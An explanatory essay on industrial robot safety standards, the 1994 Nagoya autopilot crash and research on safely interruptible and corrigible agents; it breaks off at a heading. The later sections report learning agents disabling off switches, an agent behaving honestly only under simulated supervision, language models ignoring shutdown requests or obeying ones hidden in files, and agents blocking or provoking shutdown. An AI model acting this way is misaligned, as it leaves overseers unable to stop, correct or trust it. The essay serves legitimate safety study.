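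Erdorf describes two other changes that affect people entering a cell. Where a few separate beams guard an entrance, the lowest may be no more than 200 mm above the floor, down from 300 mm, and neighbouring beams no more than 400 mm apart. The top beam must be at 900 mm, so the opening now needs at least three beams instead of two. The new edition also requires a calculation of the minimum distance between a reset button and the danger area. The old one required only that the button not be accessible from there, so people could disagree about how far someone inside could reach.

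The new edition also covers machines that move towards the person. For these, designers add the distance the machine travels while stopping. A driverless forklift moving at 1,000 mm per second might need 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to brake evenly to a halt. It would travel 100 mm before braking and another 200 mm while braking. A person walking towards it would cover 800 mm in the same half second. The forklift would therefore have to detect the person at least 1,100 mm away, plus the other allowances.

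### What changed in 2025

The new edition of ISO 10218 came out in February 2025 after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Much of the revision spells out requirements that the 2011 edition only implied. Nelson Shea writes in Machine Design that Part 1 used to require a few safety functions and now requires more than 20. She expects every robot manufacturer to have gaps to fill. Buyers can now compare two robots function by function, whereas previously both manufacturers could claim compliance and mean different things by it.

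The reliability requirements are also more specific. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by the standards committee member Matthias Umbreit, explains that the new edition largely replaces the general requirement for level d with a default level for each function, listed in Part 2. Protective stops, enabling devices and reduced speed stay at level d, while the emergency stop needs only level c. A designer can depart from the defaults, but has to do a more comprehensive risk assessment.

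At their upper limits, level c allows three times as many dangerous failures as level d. The emergency stop may be assigned the lower level because it is there for when something else has gone wrong, while the protective stop acts every time someone opens the gate. That reasoning is weaker where workers routinely use the emergency stop as a substitute for the other safeguards.

The revision also requires a "normal stop" function, for example for the end of a shift, that stops the robot safely without dropping the load. Umbreit says one purpose is to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. Less misuse would also help keep the button within its 6,500 operations.

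The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 divides robots into two classes based on their moving mass, maximum force and top speed, according to IDEC's *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026). Class I is for weak robots that pose little danger, and their safety functions usually need only performance level b. Class II covers most industrial robots. The 2011 edition applied the same requirements to a small tabletop arm as to one that lifts car bodies, which raised the small arm's cost with little gain in safety.

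The new edition replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application". This makes sense because a gentle arm can become dangerous when someone gives it a sharp tool or a heavy part. Part 2 now includes limits on force and pressure for applications in which a robot may touch people. An early edition of Part 1 set a single limit of 150 newtons or 80 watts at the tool holder, but the committee later dropped it because the force people can tolerate varies across the body. The new edition also distinguishes between a robot that pushes someone who can move away and one that clamps a hand against a surface.

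The revised standard also now covers cybersecurity where it affects safety. Speed and range limits used to depend largely on hardware such as mechanical stops and limit switches, but many are now software settings, which an intruder could change without any visible sign on the factory floor. Even before the revision, OSHA described a simple way to check whether the safety settings have changed since the last inspection, by comparing checksums (short codes calculated from the settings).

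Part 2 alone now has more than 250 pages, and Umbreit doubts that it will make designers' work easier. This matters most for small companies that build their own cells and may not realise that Part 2 applies to them. European countries must withdraw conflicting national standards by March 2027, according to BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025). Since September 2026, manufacturers have been able to use the new edition to show that they meet EU machinery law.

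### Machines that fall when the power goes off

An industrial arm bolted to the floor can usually stay up without power as long as its brakes hold, but a two-legged robot may fall because it balances by constantly adjusting its joints. Cutting its power with a category 0 stop could bring it down on the person who pressed the button.

A category 1 stop would give a walking robot time to crouch or sit before the power went off, and a category 2 stop would let it stand still with the power on. But both depend on the balance controller, which may be what has failed. The safety system on an ordinary arm can override the task program and cut the power, but on a walking robot it may have to keep part of the control software running to prevent a fall. That software therefore has to be much more reliable than a normal task program.

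The distance formula doesn't solve this either, because ISO (2024) excludes falls due to gravity from the scope of ISO 13855. A robot 1.7 metres tall that fell over without bending could hit someone about 1.7 metres from its feet, almost three times the 608 mm in the light curtain example. The distance it needs depends on its height and what it is carrying as well as how fast it stops.

ISO is developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". It covers robots with any number of legs and robots that balance on wheels, in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict their access. Novanta, a company in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which suggests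 publication around mid-2028. ISO lists the document as a committee draft under consultation, so its requirements could still change. A second part, on integrating these robots into workplaces, will follow.

Novanta says the group wants to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers decide how to achieve them. This allows different designs, such as a robot that kneels before losing power or one that falls in a controlled way. It also makes testing more important, because it is harder for an inspector to check that a robot will kneel safely on an oily floor while holding a heavy box than to check that a gate has a switch.

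For planned maintenance, a plant can hang the robot from a frame or have it sit down, then isolate it like any other machine. There is no time for that in an emergency. Until the standard is ready, the more cautious option is to keep people out of reach of a falling robot, but this gives up much of the benefit of a robot that can walk among them.

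## An autopilot that worked against its pilots: Nagoya, 1994

An airliner needs active control to stay in the air, just as a walking robot needs it to stay upright, so pilots can't make the aircraft safe by switching everything off. If its automation does something they don't want, they have to take over in flight.

On 26 April 1994, China Airlines flight 140, an Airbus A300-600R from Taipei, crashed at Nagoya Airport in Japan. About a minute before the crash, a pilot and the autopilot had worked against each other for half a minute. Of the 271 people on board, 264 died, and the seven survivors were seriously injured. The fullest account is the Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996). The commission found no malfunction that contributed to the accident, and its computer simulation indicated that the autopilot had moved the tail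 as designed.

### A hundred seconds

The first officer was flying the approach by hand while the captain monitored it. They were using the instrument landing system, which Ladkin (1996) describes as two radio beams, one marking the runway's centreline and the other sloping down to the touchdown zone. At 20:14:05 local time, about 1,070 feet up, the first officer triggered the go lever by mistake. This lever selects go-around mode, which pilots use to abandon a landing and climb away. It sits just below the thrust lever's knob and moves in the same direction as the thrust lever does when a pilot reduces thrust.

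Engine thrust increased and the aircraft levelled off above its proper path. The captain noticed the mistake and told the first officer to "disengage it". The first officer pushed the control column forward to get back down. Thirteen seconds after the mistake, one of the pilots switched on both autopilots. The commission could not establish which pilot, but thought he may have wanted help returning to the landing path. Go-around mode was still selected, so the autopilots began to fly a go-around.

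Two parts of the tail raise and lower the nose. The elevators are hinged surfaces that follow the control column. The tailplane, to which they are attached, can itself tilt, and pilots or the autopilot use this to relieve a continuous load on the column. Pilots call this trimming. In go-around mode, a pilot who pushed hard enough could override the autopilot's control of the elevators, but the autopilot still controlled the tailplane. The first officer's push therefore turned the elevators nose-down while the autopilot tilted the tailplane nose-up:

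| Time | Event | Elevators (nose-down) | Tailplane (nose-up) | Nose above horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20:14:05 | First officer triggers the go lever | 0.3° | 5.3° | 4.0° |
| 20:14:18 | A pilot switches on the autopilots | 3.5° | 5.3° | 5.3° |
| 20:14:31 | First officer keeps pushing | 6.0° | 9.5° | 1.8° |
| 20:14:37 | Tailplane nears its limit | 8.5° | 12.3° | 3.5° |
| 20:14:49 | First officer disconnects the autopilots | 9.9° | 12.3° | 5.5° |
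| 20:15:03 | Captain takes over | 14.1° | 12.3° | 10.6° |
| 20:15:11 | Captain abandons the landing | 14.1° | 12.3° | 21.5° |

At first the push seemed to work. With the thrust also reduced, the nose dropped and the aircraft began to descend. But a degree of tailplane movement has much more effect than a degree of elevator movement, and the nose soon began to rise again. The captain pointed out twice more that the aircraft was in go-around mode. The pilots probably tried to leave that mode by selecting landing mode, which did not work on this aircraft.

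The first officer disconnected the autopilots after 31 seconds, but the tailplane stayed at the angle they had set. He told the captain, "Sir, I still cannot push it down."

Eight seconds after the disconnection, a separate system that protects against stalling increased thrust to maximum. The engines hang below the wings, so the extra thrust pushed the nose up further. The captain took over and pushed the column fully forward, but the aircraft climbed. He then gave up the landing and added thrust again. The nose rose to more than 52 degrees, and the aircraft lost speed and stalled. It hit the ground at 20:15:45, 100 seconds after the first officer had touched the lever.

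### Why a steady push stops working

An autopilot is a feedback controller, like the one that drives a robot arm's motors harder when a worker pushes the arm aside. It normally treats both a gust and a pilot's push on the control column as disturbances that move the aircraft away from its target, and corrects for them. Many controllers also keep adding to their correction for as long as any difference from the target remains, which lets them cancel a constant disturbance completely.

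Consider a much simpler controller than the A300's, with a target nose angle of 10 degrees. A person pushes hard enough to lower the nose by 8 degrees. Once a second, the controller measures the remaining error and adds half of it to its correction:

Nose angle = 10 + correction − push

New correction = old correction + ½ × (10 − nose angle)

| Second | Push | Correction | Nose angle |
|---|---|---|---|
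| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10° |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 2° |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 6° |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 8° |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 9° |
| 5 | 0 (person lets go) | 7.5 | 17.5° |
| 6 | 0 | 3.75 | 13.75° |

By the fourth second, the person is pushing as hard as before but has lowered the nose by only one degree. Pushing harder would help briefly, until the controller cancelled the extra push too. When the person lets go, nothing opposes the accumulated correction and the nose jumps to 17.5 degrees. The controller removes the correction over the next few seconds if it stays on, but if someone switches it off at the fifth second, the correction remains and the nose stays too high.

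Something similar happened at Nagoya, although the first officer pushed harder over time and the real aircraft responded in more complicated ways. The autopilot's corrections had built up in the tailplane's position. Disconnecting the autopilot stopped it from adding more, but only the pilots could then undo those corrections, and they apparently did not realise how far the tailplane had moved.

In the factory cases, the driverless forklift and the robot that killed Wanda Holbrook were continuing their tasks when someone was in the way. The A300's autopilot instead responded to the pilot's action, and opposed it more strongly the longer it lasted. Unlike an agent that plans around a shutdown, it had no model of the pilot and no aim of staying switched on. It treated the push as a disturbance and opposed it using only a target and a way to keep correcting towards that target.

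### A modification that waited for a breakdown

The effect of pushing on the A300's control column depended on the autopilot's mode. While the autopilot was joining the landing beam, it adjusted the flight path in response to a push. In most other modes, a force of more than 15 kg disconnected the autopilot. In go-around mode, a push did neither. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission thought experience with pushes that adjusted the flight path might have led the pilots to believe they could override the autopilot throughout the approach.

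Three earlier crews had similar trouble in Airbus aircraft. In 1985, pilots who apparently thought the autopilot was off pushed the control column against it until the tailplane reached its nose-up limit. In 1989, a captain approaching Helsinki triggered the go lever by mistake and pushed the column to avoid an unpleasant climb. The nose rose to 35.5 degrees before the crew recovered by trimming by hand. In 1991, a crew at Moscow deliberately selected a go-around but pushed to make the climb gentler. The aircraft pitched up to 88 degrees and repeatedly stalled and climbed before the crew regained control.

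After the 1985 incident, Airbus introduced the 15 kg disconnection, but not for go-around mode or the last part of an automatic landing. On 24 June 1993 it issued service bulletin A300-22-6021, which extended the disconnection to go-around mode above 400 feet. The commission concluded that this would have disconnected the autopilots at Nagoya. The aircraft's manual supports that conclusion, because it gives the force needed to override the elevators nose-down as about 20 kg, above the 15 kg threshold.

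Airbus had classified the modification as "Recommended" rather than "Mandatory". China Airlines received the bulletin in July 1993, judged the modification not urgent and decided to modify each flight control computer when it next needed repair. The airline had sent eight of these for repair in 1992, so it could reasonably have expected to start soon. But none failed between the bulletin and the crash, so the airline modified none of them.

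Under this plan, a safety improvement had to wait for unrelated breakdowns. Even at the 1992 rate, modifying the 12 computers in the airline's six aircraft and the six spare computers would have taken more than two years. After the crash, Taiwan's aviation authority ordered the work on 3 May 1994, and the airline finished it by 7 September. Airbus made the modification mandatory in December, following a French order.

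France's accident investigators, whose comments appear in the commission's report, put more weight on basic flying technique. Pilots learn to disconnect automation when it does something unexpected and to trim away a heavy load on the column. The investigators argued that both pilots had time to do this, and noted that the 1989 crew had recovered by trimming. According to his training record, the first officer had done a simulator exercise on this kind of autopilot misuse in 1992, though the commission could not establish how it went.

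These points show that recovery was possible, but not that training is a sufficient remedy. Four crews pushed against an engaged autopilot within about nine years, and the last crew included a pilot whose training record listed the exercise. The commission argued that routine training has limits because people think less well under high stress. It recommended that Airbus and the French authorities review the design with this in mind.

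### The cost of making an autopilot give way

One remedy is to let a firm push disconnect the autopilot in every mode. Four months after the crash, the US transport accident board wrote to the country's aviation regulator that Boeing and Douglas autopilots had several ways to disconnect when pilots acted against them, and that these worked at any altitude (NTSB, 1994). The board thought the accident would probably not have happened if the A300's autopilot had disconnected when the first officer pushed.

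The drawback is that pilots may disconnect the autopilot by accident. Someone who grips the column in turbulence may not intend to take over, and losing the autopilot during an automatic landing in fog would leave the crew only seconds to react. In its bulletin, Airbus listed fewer unwanted disconnections when a pilot grips the column firmly as one benefit of its new software. A higher threshold makes accidental disconnections rarer, but a hesitant pilot can then push for longer without gaining control. Whatever the threshold, the disconnection needs a clear warning so that the crew knows the autopilot is no longer flying.

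Airbus kept the exemption below 400 feet, arguing that pilots would need only slight inputs there. The NTSB objected that the tailplane could still reach its limit before landing. At Nagoya, the tailplane took about 18 seconds to reach nearly full nose-up, less than the 24 seconds an aircraft descending at 1,000 feet per minute takes to cover the last 400 feet. The French investigators later wrote that a further order would deal with lower heights.

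Another remedy is to show pilots what the automation is doing. The A300 already displayed "GO AROUND", and the captain read it correctly, but he did not know how to leave the mode or that the tailplane was moving. The display could also mislead pilots, because selecting a new vertical mode removed the words even though part of the go-around function stayed active. The tailplane's position indicators were outside the pilots' normal view in a dark cockpit.

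An earlier version of the aircraft's design included a sound that played whenever the tailplane moved. British regulators found it excessive during automatic landings and asked Airbus to reduce it, and Airbus removed it entirely for flight under autopilot. The French investigators opposed adding another alarm because too many alarms make flying less safe. This is a good argument against a sound that accompanies every routine adjustment, but a weaker one against an alarm that sounds only when the tailplane and elevators have moved in opposite directions for several seconds, which should rarely happen in normal flight.

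Pilots also need one action that always disconnects the autopilot. Each control wheel on the A300 had a button for this, but a pilot would press it only after realising that the autopilot was on and causing the problem. From the cockpit recording, the first officer seems to have used his trim switch two seconds after the autopilots came on. The switch did nothing in go-around mode, whereas the NTSB lists the trim switch among the ways to disconnect Boeing and Douglas autopilots. If the switch had disconnected the autopilots here, it would have done so before the tailplane had moved far. Accepting more actions as a command to disconnect would, again, lead to more accidental disconnections.

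Even when the disconnect button works, the pilot gets the aircraft back in whatever condition the autopilot has left it. Nine days after the crash, Airbus warned airlines that pilots should expect the aircraft to be out of trim when they disconnected an autopilot they had been overriding. Designers could make the tailplane return to its earlier position automatically, but it is a powerful surface, and moving it while the pilot is pushing hard could make the nose drop when the aircraft is close to the ground. It is safer to disconnect early, before the autopilot has moved the tailplane far.

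The autopilot at Nagoya opposed a continuous push on the controls, whereas software called MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX stopped when pilots corrected it and then acted again. MCAS tilted the tailplane to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's official investigation found that a faulty sensor reading had triggered MCAS repeatedly. The pilots could interrupt it with their trim switches, but it started again if the reading was still high five seconds after they released them. They countered it more than 20 times. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had met the same fault, used a pair of switches to cut power to the tailplane's motor, and landed safely. The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed in March 2019 and killed 157 people, also cut the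 power. According to Ethiopia's preliminary report, they then could not trim by hand. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Boeing's redesign compares two sensors and allows only one activation for each high reading.

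## Learning agents that are interrupted repeatedly

Unlike the autopilot at Nagoya, which ran the same program before and after the pilots intervened, a machine that learns can change because people interrupt it. The change may make it harder to interrupt next time. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong analysed this problem for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward.

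"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that can stay indoors and sort boxes for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1, because carrying is more important. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it does, someone switches it off and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. Counting only these rewards, the interruptions reduce the average reward for carrying to 0.5, which is less than the reward for sorting, so the robot may learn to stay indoors.

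The operator interrupted the robot only to keep it dry, but the robot learns from the interruption as if it were part of the task. If the robot could disable its off switch, it could learn to do that for the same reason. It could also learn to seek interruptions if they raised its reward.

### The interruption scheme

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions, and an interruption replaces that policy for a while. The scheme has three parts:

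- The initiation function, I, is a number from 0 to 1 that depends on what has happened so far. For example, it could be 1 when an operator has pressed the button and 0 otherwise.
- θ (theta) is the probability that an interruption takes effect when I is 1.
- The interruption policy, π<sub>INT</sub>, is what the agent does meanwhile, such as stopping all motion or stepping back from a cliff.

If π is the agent's ordinary policy, the probability that it takes action a is:

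θ × I × π<sub>INT</sub>(a) + (1 − θ × I) × π(a)

Suppose the operator has pressed the button while the robot would otherwise carry a box. If the interruption policy is to stand still and θ is 0.9, the robot stands still with probability 0.9 and carries the box with probability 0.1. θ describes how often the button works when pressed, not how often people press it, and the designer deliberately sets it below 1.

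An agent has to keep trying different actions to learn their value. If an interruption always takes effect in some situation, the agent never finds out what its other actions would have achieved there. The probability θ that an interruption takes effect therefore has to stay below 1 while the agent learns, but it also has to approach 1, or the button would never become reliable.

One of the paper's schedules satisfies both requirements. With its constants set to 1, on the nth visit to a situation the agent tries a random action with probability 1/√n, and an interruption fails with probability 1/√n. Both happen with probability 1/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so uninterrupted experiments never stop occurring. If interruptions failed with probability 1/n instead, the combined probability would be 1/n<sup>1.5</sup>. Those probabilities add up to only about 2.6 over infinitely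 many visits, so the uninterrupted experiments would eventually stop.

Under the slower schedule, the button works 90% of the time on the 100th visit and 99% of the time on the 10,000th. A designer can choose a smaller constant so that it works 90% of the time on the first visit and 99% on the 100th, but the agent then experiments a tenth as often. Neither setting would be acceptable for an emergency stop in a factory. A designer could add a separate switch that always works, but the proof would no longer hold for situations in which people always use that switch.

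Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, for any initiation function and any interruption policy, some schedule of θ rising to 1 lets the agent's ordinary policy become optimal for the task without interruptions. Such an agent should eventually act as if people will never interrupt it again, however often they have done so before. The strong version of the definition requires the reward it loses compared with the best policy to shrink to zero, while the weak version requires this only of the average loss over time.

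### One interrupted step under two learning rules

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning algorithms. Each keeps a table with an estimate of the total future reward from taking each action in each situation. Rewards count for less the later they arrive, and the discount factor γ (gamma) sets how much less. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate for the action it took part of the way towards a target:

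Q-learning target = reward + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa target = reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

The difference matters when an interruption replaces the next action. This version of the warehouse example uses the rewards from one of the paper's proofs, with γ = 0.5. The robot earns 0.9 for sorting, which leaves it indoors, and 1 for going outside. Once outside, it earns another 1 for carrying a box or 0 if someone shuts it down. In both cases, it is then back indoors.

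Without interruptions, the best policy earns 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. The correct estimates are therefore:

| Where the robot is | Action | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Indoors | Go out | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.0 |
| Indoors | Sort | 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9 |
| Outdoors | Carry a box | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.0 |
| Outdoors | Shut down | 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 |

Suppose the robot has learned these values. It goes out, earns 1, and the operator shuts it down. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available outdoors, which is carrying a box, so its target for going out is 1 + 0.5 × 2.0 = 2.0 and its estimate doesn't change. Sarsa uses the value of the shutdown, so its target is 1 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 1.5. If Sarsa moves its estimate halfway to the target, the estimate for going out falls from 2.0 to 1.75. Sorting is worth 1.9, so a single interruption is enough to keep the robot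 indoors.

With smaller updates this takes longer, but the result is the same. If the operator interrupts half the trips, Sarsa's estimates settle at 1.70 for going out and 1.80 for sorting. If the operator interrupts every trip, the estimate for going out falls to 1.45. Q-learning keeps its original estimates in both cases, as long as it continues to try every action.

Sarsa is right about its surroundings, because a robot that sorts does earn more if the rain continues. Q-learning is unbiased only with respect to the task without interruptions. It assumes that the robot will be free to choose its best action next time, which is often false.

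The paper's fix, Safe Sarsa, replaces the forced action in the update with an action drawn from the agent's own policy. In the example, that action is carrying a box, so the target goes back to 2.0.

Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data is also likely to introduce a bias, a problem that *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* examines. Suppose a robot can take a path along a cliff, and an operator has to stop it on half its trips because it is heading for the edge. If those trips were deleted, the data would contain only successes, and the path would look perfectly safe.

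### Tests with an off switch

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) tested two algorithms in a small simulated warehouse. The direct route to the goal passed through a square where the agent had a 50% chance of being stuck until the episode ended, losing a point at every step. The agent could take a longer route to press a button that disabled this interruption. A2C, which adjusts its policy directly, learned to press the button, but Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, did not.

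Rainbow's result depended on a small change to the code. When an interruption overrode an action, the algorithm had to learn from the action that was carried out, not the one it had proposed. Otherwise it would have attributed the consequences of the interruption to its proposed action. A designer can therefore pick a suitable algorithm and still lose the benefit by recording the wrong action. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) proposes another way to keep interruptions out of the agent's experience: continuing the episode in a simulation while a person controls the real robot.

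Leike and colleagues' results fit a common distinction between off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning, which can learn about one policy while following another, and on-policy algorithms such as Sarsa. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that this distinction doesn't fully explain whether an agent learns to resist interruption. The paper's "virtual Sarsa" is on-policy and works on the same principle as Safe Sarsa, but it left the off switch alone in a similar test. Ordinary Sarsa learned to disable the switch, as did an evolution strategy, which tries variations of a whole policy and favours those that score best. The outcome depends on whether the algorithm's objective includes the effect of the overrides.

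An agent whose objective leaves out overrides will ignore changes to its actions, whether they come from its operator or from damage to itself. In another of Langlois and Everitt's tests, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. The two algorithms that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, and the two that disabled the switch avoided it. A designer can sometimes get the agent to avoid damage by recording damage as part of the environment and only the operator's interventions as overrides.

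In a third test, an agent could do a job honestly for 2 points or exploit a flaw in the scoring for 3. A supervisor first ran the agent's policy in a simulation. If the agent exploited the flaw, the supervisor aborted the real job and the agent lost 3 points. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa tried to exploit the flaw in both the simulation and the real job, so the supervisor kept catching them. The evolution strategy learned to behave honestly in the simulation and exploit the flaw in the real job. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa earned less but were arguably preferable, because their behaviour had the unexpected benefit of making the flaw obvious.

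### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee describes what happens in the limit, so an operator can't use it to predict how the agent will behave after 50 interruptions. Some later work gives results for finite periods. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that hands control to a trusted mentor when its predicted reward falls too low, and bounds how far the agent falls short of the best mentor over any number of steps. However, the agent is theoretical and relies on a prediction method that no computer can carry out exactly.

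The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume a limited number of situations, each of which the agent can reach from any other. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether algorithms that search directly for a good policy can easily be made safe to interrupt. This gap matters because developers often train language models with such algorithms. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) shows that policy gradients, a common family of these algorithms, learn nothing from a step at which someone overrides the agent. The agent can therefore remain unreliable in the situations where people often have to step in. It also still has an incentive to avoid interruptions, because the algorithm scores earlier steps by a total reward that the interruption has reduced. A2C, which learned to press the button, is a policy-gradient algorithm.

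Orseau and Armstrong do cover one agent that plans ahead using a model of its environment, an idealised planner that no computer could run. They prove the weak version of safe interruptibility for it in deterministic environments. The planner evaluates its plans as though its actions will always be carried out, so the proof doesn't extend to an agent that models its operators, predicts when they will press the button and plans around them. In *Interruptibility*, an entry on the wiki Arbital, Yudkowsky (2017) objects to media coverage that presented the paper as a general solution to the problem of AI systems preventing people from switching them off. Solving that problem requires an agent whose goals give it no reason to interfere, which is the aim of proposals such as utility indifference and the off-switch game.

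Another assumption is that the designer has already given the agent the correct reward. This is reasonable for the robot in the rain, which was doing nothing wrong. But operators often interrupt a machine because it is behaving badly, and a safely interruptible agent is designed not to learn from the interruption. If its reward favours a shortcut past a busy workbench, it will take the shortcut again once the interruption ends, unless someone corrects the reward.

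The word "safely" also refers only to learning. The definition allows any interruption policy, including one that makes a magnetic gripper drop the blank it is holding. Designers have to work out a safe state for each machine, as they would for one that doesn't learn.

If an operator stops the robot for maintenance at 2 a.m. every night, the robot should ideally finish its job or put down its load beforehand. To do so, it has to take the interruption into account, which a safely interruptible agent learns not to do. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

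### Several agents learning together

An agent can also learn from interruptions to other agents. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake, which slows both cars down. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind because he is afraid of a collision. Bob's car loses some reward for following too closely but gains more by reaching its destination sooner, so it learns to tailgate. Adam's controls still work, but he is now afraid to use them, even when there is snow on the road.

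When several agents learn together, the best policy for one depends on what the others do, so Orseau and Armstrong's definition no longer works well. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead require that interruptions not affect any learning update and that the agents can still try every combination of actions. Q-learning meets these conditions if each agent can observe the others' actions, because it can then attribute a poor result to the right combination.

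Safe interruptibility fails when agents observe only their own actions. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if their choices match. The second agent currently prefers 1 but tries a random action 10% of the time, so it chooses 0 in 5% of rounds. If interruptions force it to choose 1 in 90% of rounds, it chooses 0 in only 0.5%. The first agent then earns a point from choosing 0 only a tenth as often, and it cannot tell why from its own data.

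The remedy is to signal to every agent when someone interrupts any of them, so that they all discard the data from that step. Discarding data is acceptable here because, unlike in the cliff example, whether an interruption happens doesn't depend on how the step turned out. But every agent has to receive the signal, which may be hard to arrange for cars made by different companies.

An attempt to stop a group of AI agents may miss work that one agent has delegated to others. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) calls for reliable tracking of all delegated work, so that an interruption can reach it, and for procedures for resuming safely if the interruption proves unnecessary.

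### Agents built on language models

Developers usually keep a language model's parameters fixed while people use it. Stopping an AI agent today therefore has no effect on how it handles tomorrow's task, unless the developer later trains the model on records of what happened. Training can affect a model's response to shutdown even when it includes no interruptions. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that models with more training on human ratings expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. The models expressed this preference in answers to questionnaires, which are weak evidence of what an agent would do during a task.

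Interruptions in Orseau and Armstrong's scheme replace the agent's actions directly, but a stop message does not. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes an instruction as one more consideration that the model weighs, however firmly someone phrases it. But the model's output has no effect until another program carries it out, so whoever controls that program can stop the agent whatever the model produces. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends building stop mechanisms at this level, outside the agent's reasoning. Its definition of interruptibility, unlike Orseau and Armstrong's, also includes being able to reverse an agent's actions.

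A model's reasoning can be harder to stop cleanly than its actions. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) interrupted models partway through maths and programming problems. When the researchers ended the reasoning early and demanded an answer, the models often kept reasoning inside the answer, making it up to ten times longer. When asked to hurry, some models stopped reasoning at once and answered wrongly. New information introduced late in the reasoning reduced accuracy by up to 60%. The main tests used fairly small models with public weights, because the interfaces to commercial models did not allow this kind of interruption.

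Users may also interrupt an agent to change its task. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) sent agents new instructions about 60% of the way through 165 web tasks. When the message added a requirement, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about 55% of the tasks within 30 further actions, and the weakest completed about 23%. The main comparison was with agents that never received the message, so it doesn't show how many tasks the agents would have failed even with the full instructions from the start.

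Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested requests to stop altogether in *ShutdownMod*. They inserted six kinds of shutdown request at ten points in recorded software tasks and gave the records to seven models, for 63,000 tests in total. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from the trusted operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of tests, depending on the set of tasks. In separate runs without the signature system, failure rates were mostly higher. On command-line tasks, for example, Claude Fable 5's failure rate rose from 0% to 23%.

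A model that stops readily can also be easier for an outsider to stop. Biyani and colleagues hid shutdown requests, again without signatures, in files and query results that the agents read during their work. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Fable 5 in one. Orseau and Armstrong had partly anticipated this problem. They wanted agents to be interruptible only in ways their designers specified, such as by a digitally signed message. These tests used models that were no longer learning, so the low rates with signatures don't show what a model would learn from training on thousands of tasks that operators had cut short. *Towards shutdownable agents* addresses training by rewarding agents for being neutral about how long they run.

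## Agents with no reason to prevent or cause their own shutdown

Safe interruptibility doesn't cover an agent that predicts when someone will press its off switch and uses that prediction in its plans. Several researchers have tried to design goals that would give such an agent no reason to interfere. Most of their results concern idealised agents that always choose the action with the highest expected score, where the score measures how well an outcome meets the agent's goals.

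Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, reduced the problem to an agent with one task and one shutdown button. The agent should:

- shut down when someone presses the button;
- not prevent anyone from pressing it;
- not press it or cause anyone else to press it;
- build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands;
- otherwise do its task as well as it can.

Under their broader definition of corrigibility, the agent would also repair a broken shutdown button, or at least tell its programmers about the fault.

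### Rewarding the agent for shutting down

A simple approach is to give the agent one score for its task and another for shutting down when someone presses the shutdown button. The shutdown score is hard to choose. Suppose the task is worth 10 points and the button has a 50% chance of being pressed. The agent can leave the button alone, block it or provoke people into pressing it. Blocking lowers the chance of a press to 10%, and provoking raises it to 90%. Either one reduces the task score to 9.

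| Shutdown score | Leave the button alone | Block it | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.0 | **8.5** | 4.5 |
| 16 | 13.0 | 9.7 | **15.3** |
| 10 | **10.0** | 9.1 | 9.9 |

The agent blocks the button if the shutdown score is too low and provokes a press if it is too high. Soares and colleagues consider the second outcome potentially very dangerous. An agent that can't reach its own button might do harm on purpose so that people shut it down.

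A shutdown score of 10 removes the agent's incentives to prevent or cause its own shutdown only while the task is worth 10. If a new opportunity raised the task's value to 1,000, the agent would again have a reason to block the shutdown button.

Programmers could penalize the agent for blocking its shutdown button or deceiving people. Soares and colleagues object that the agent would still gain from avoiding shutdown, so it would search for methods that the penalty didn't cover. They compare this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

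### Utility indifference

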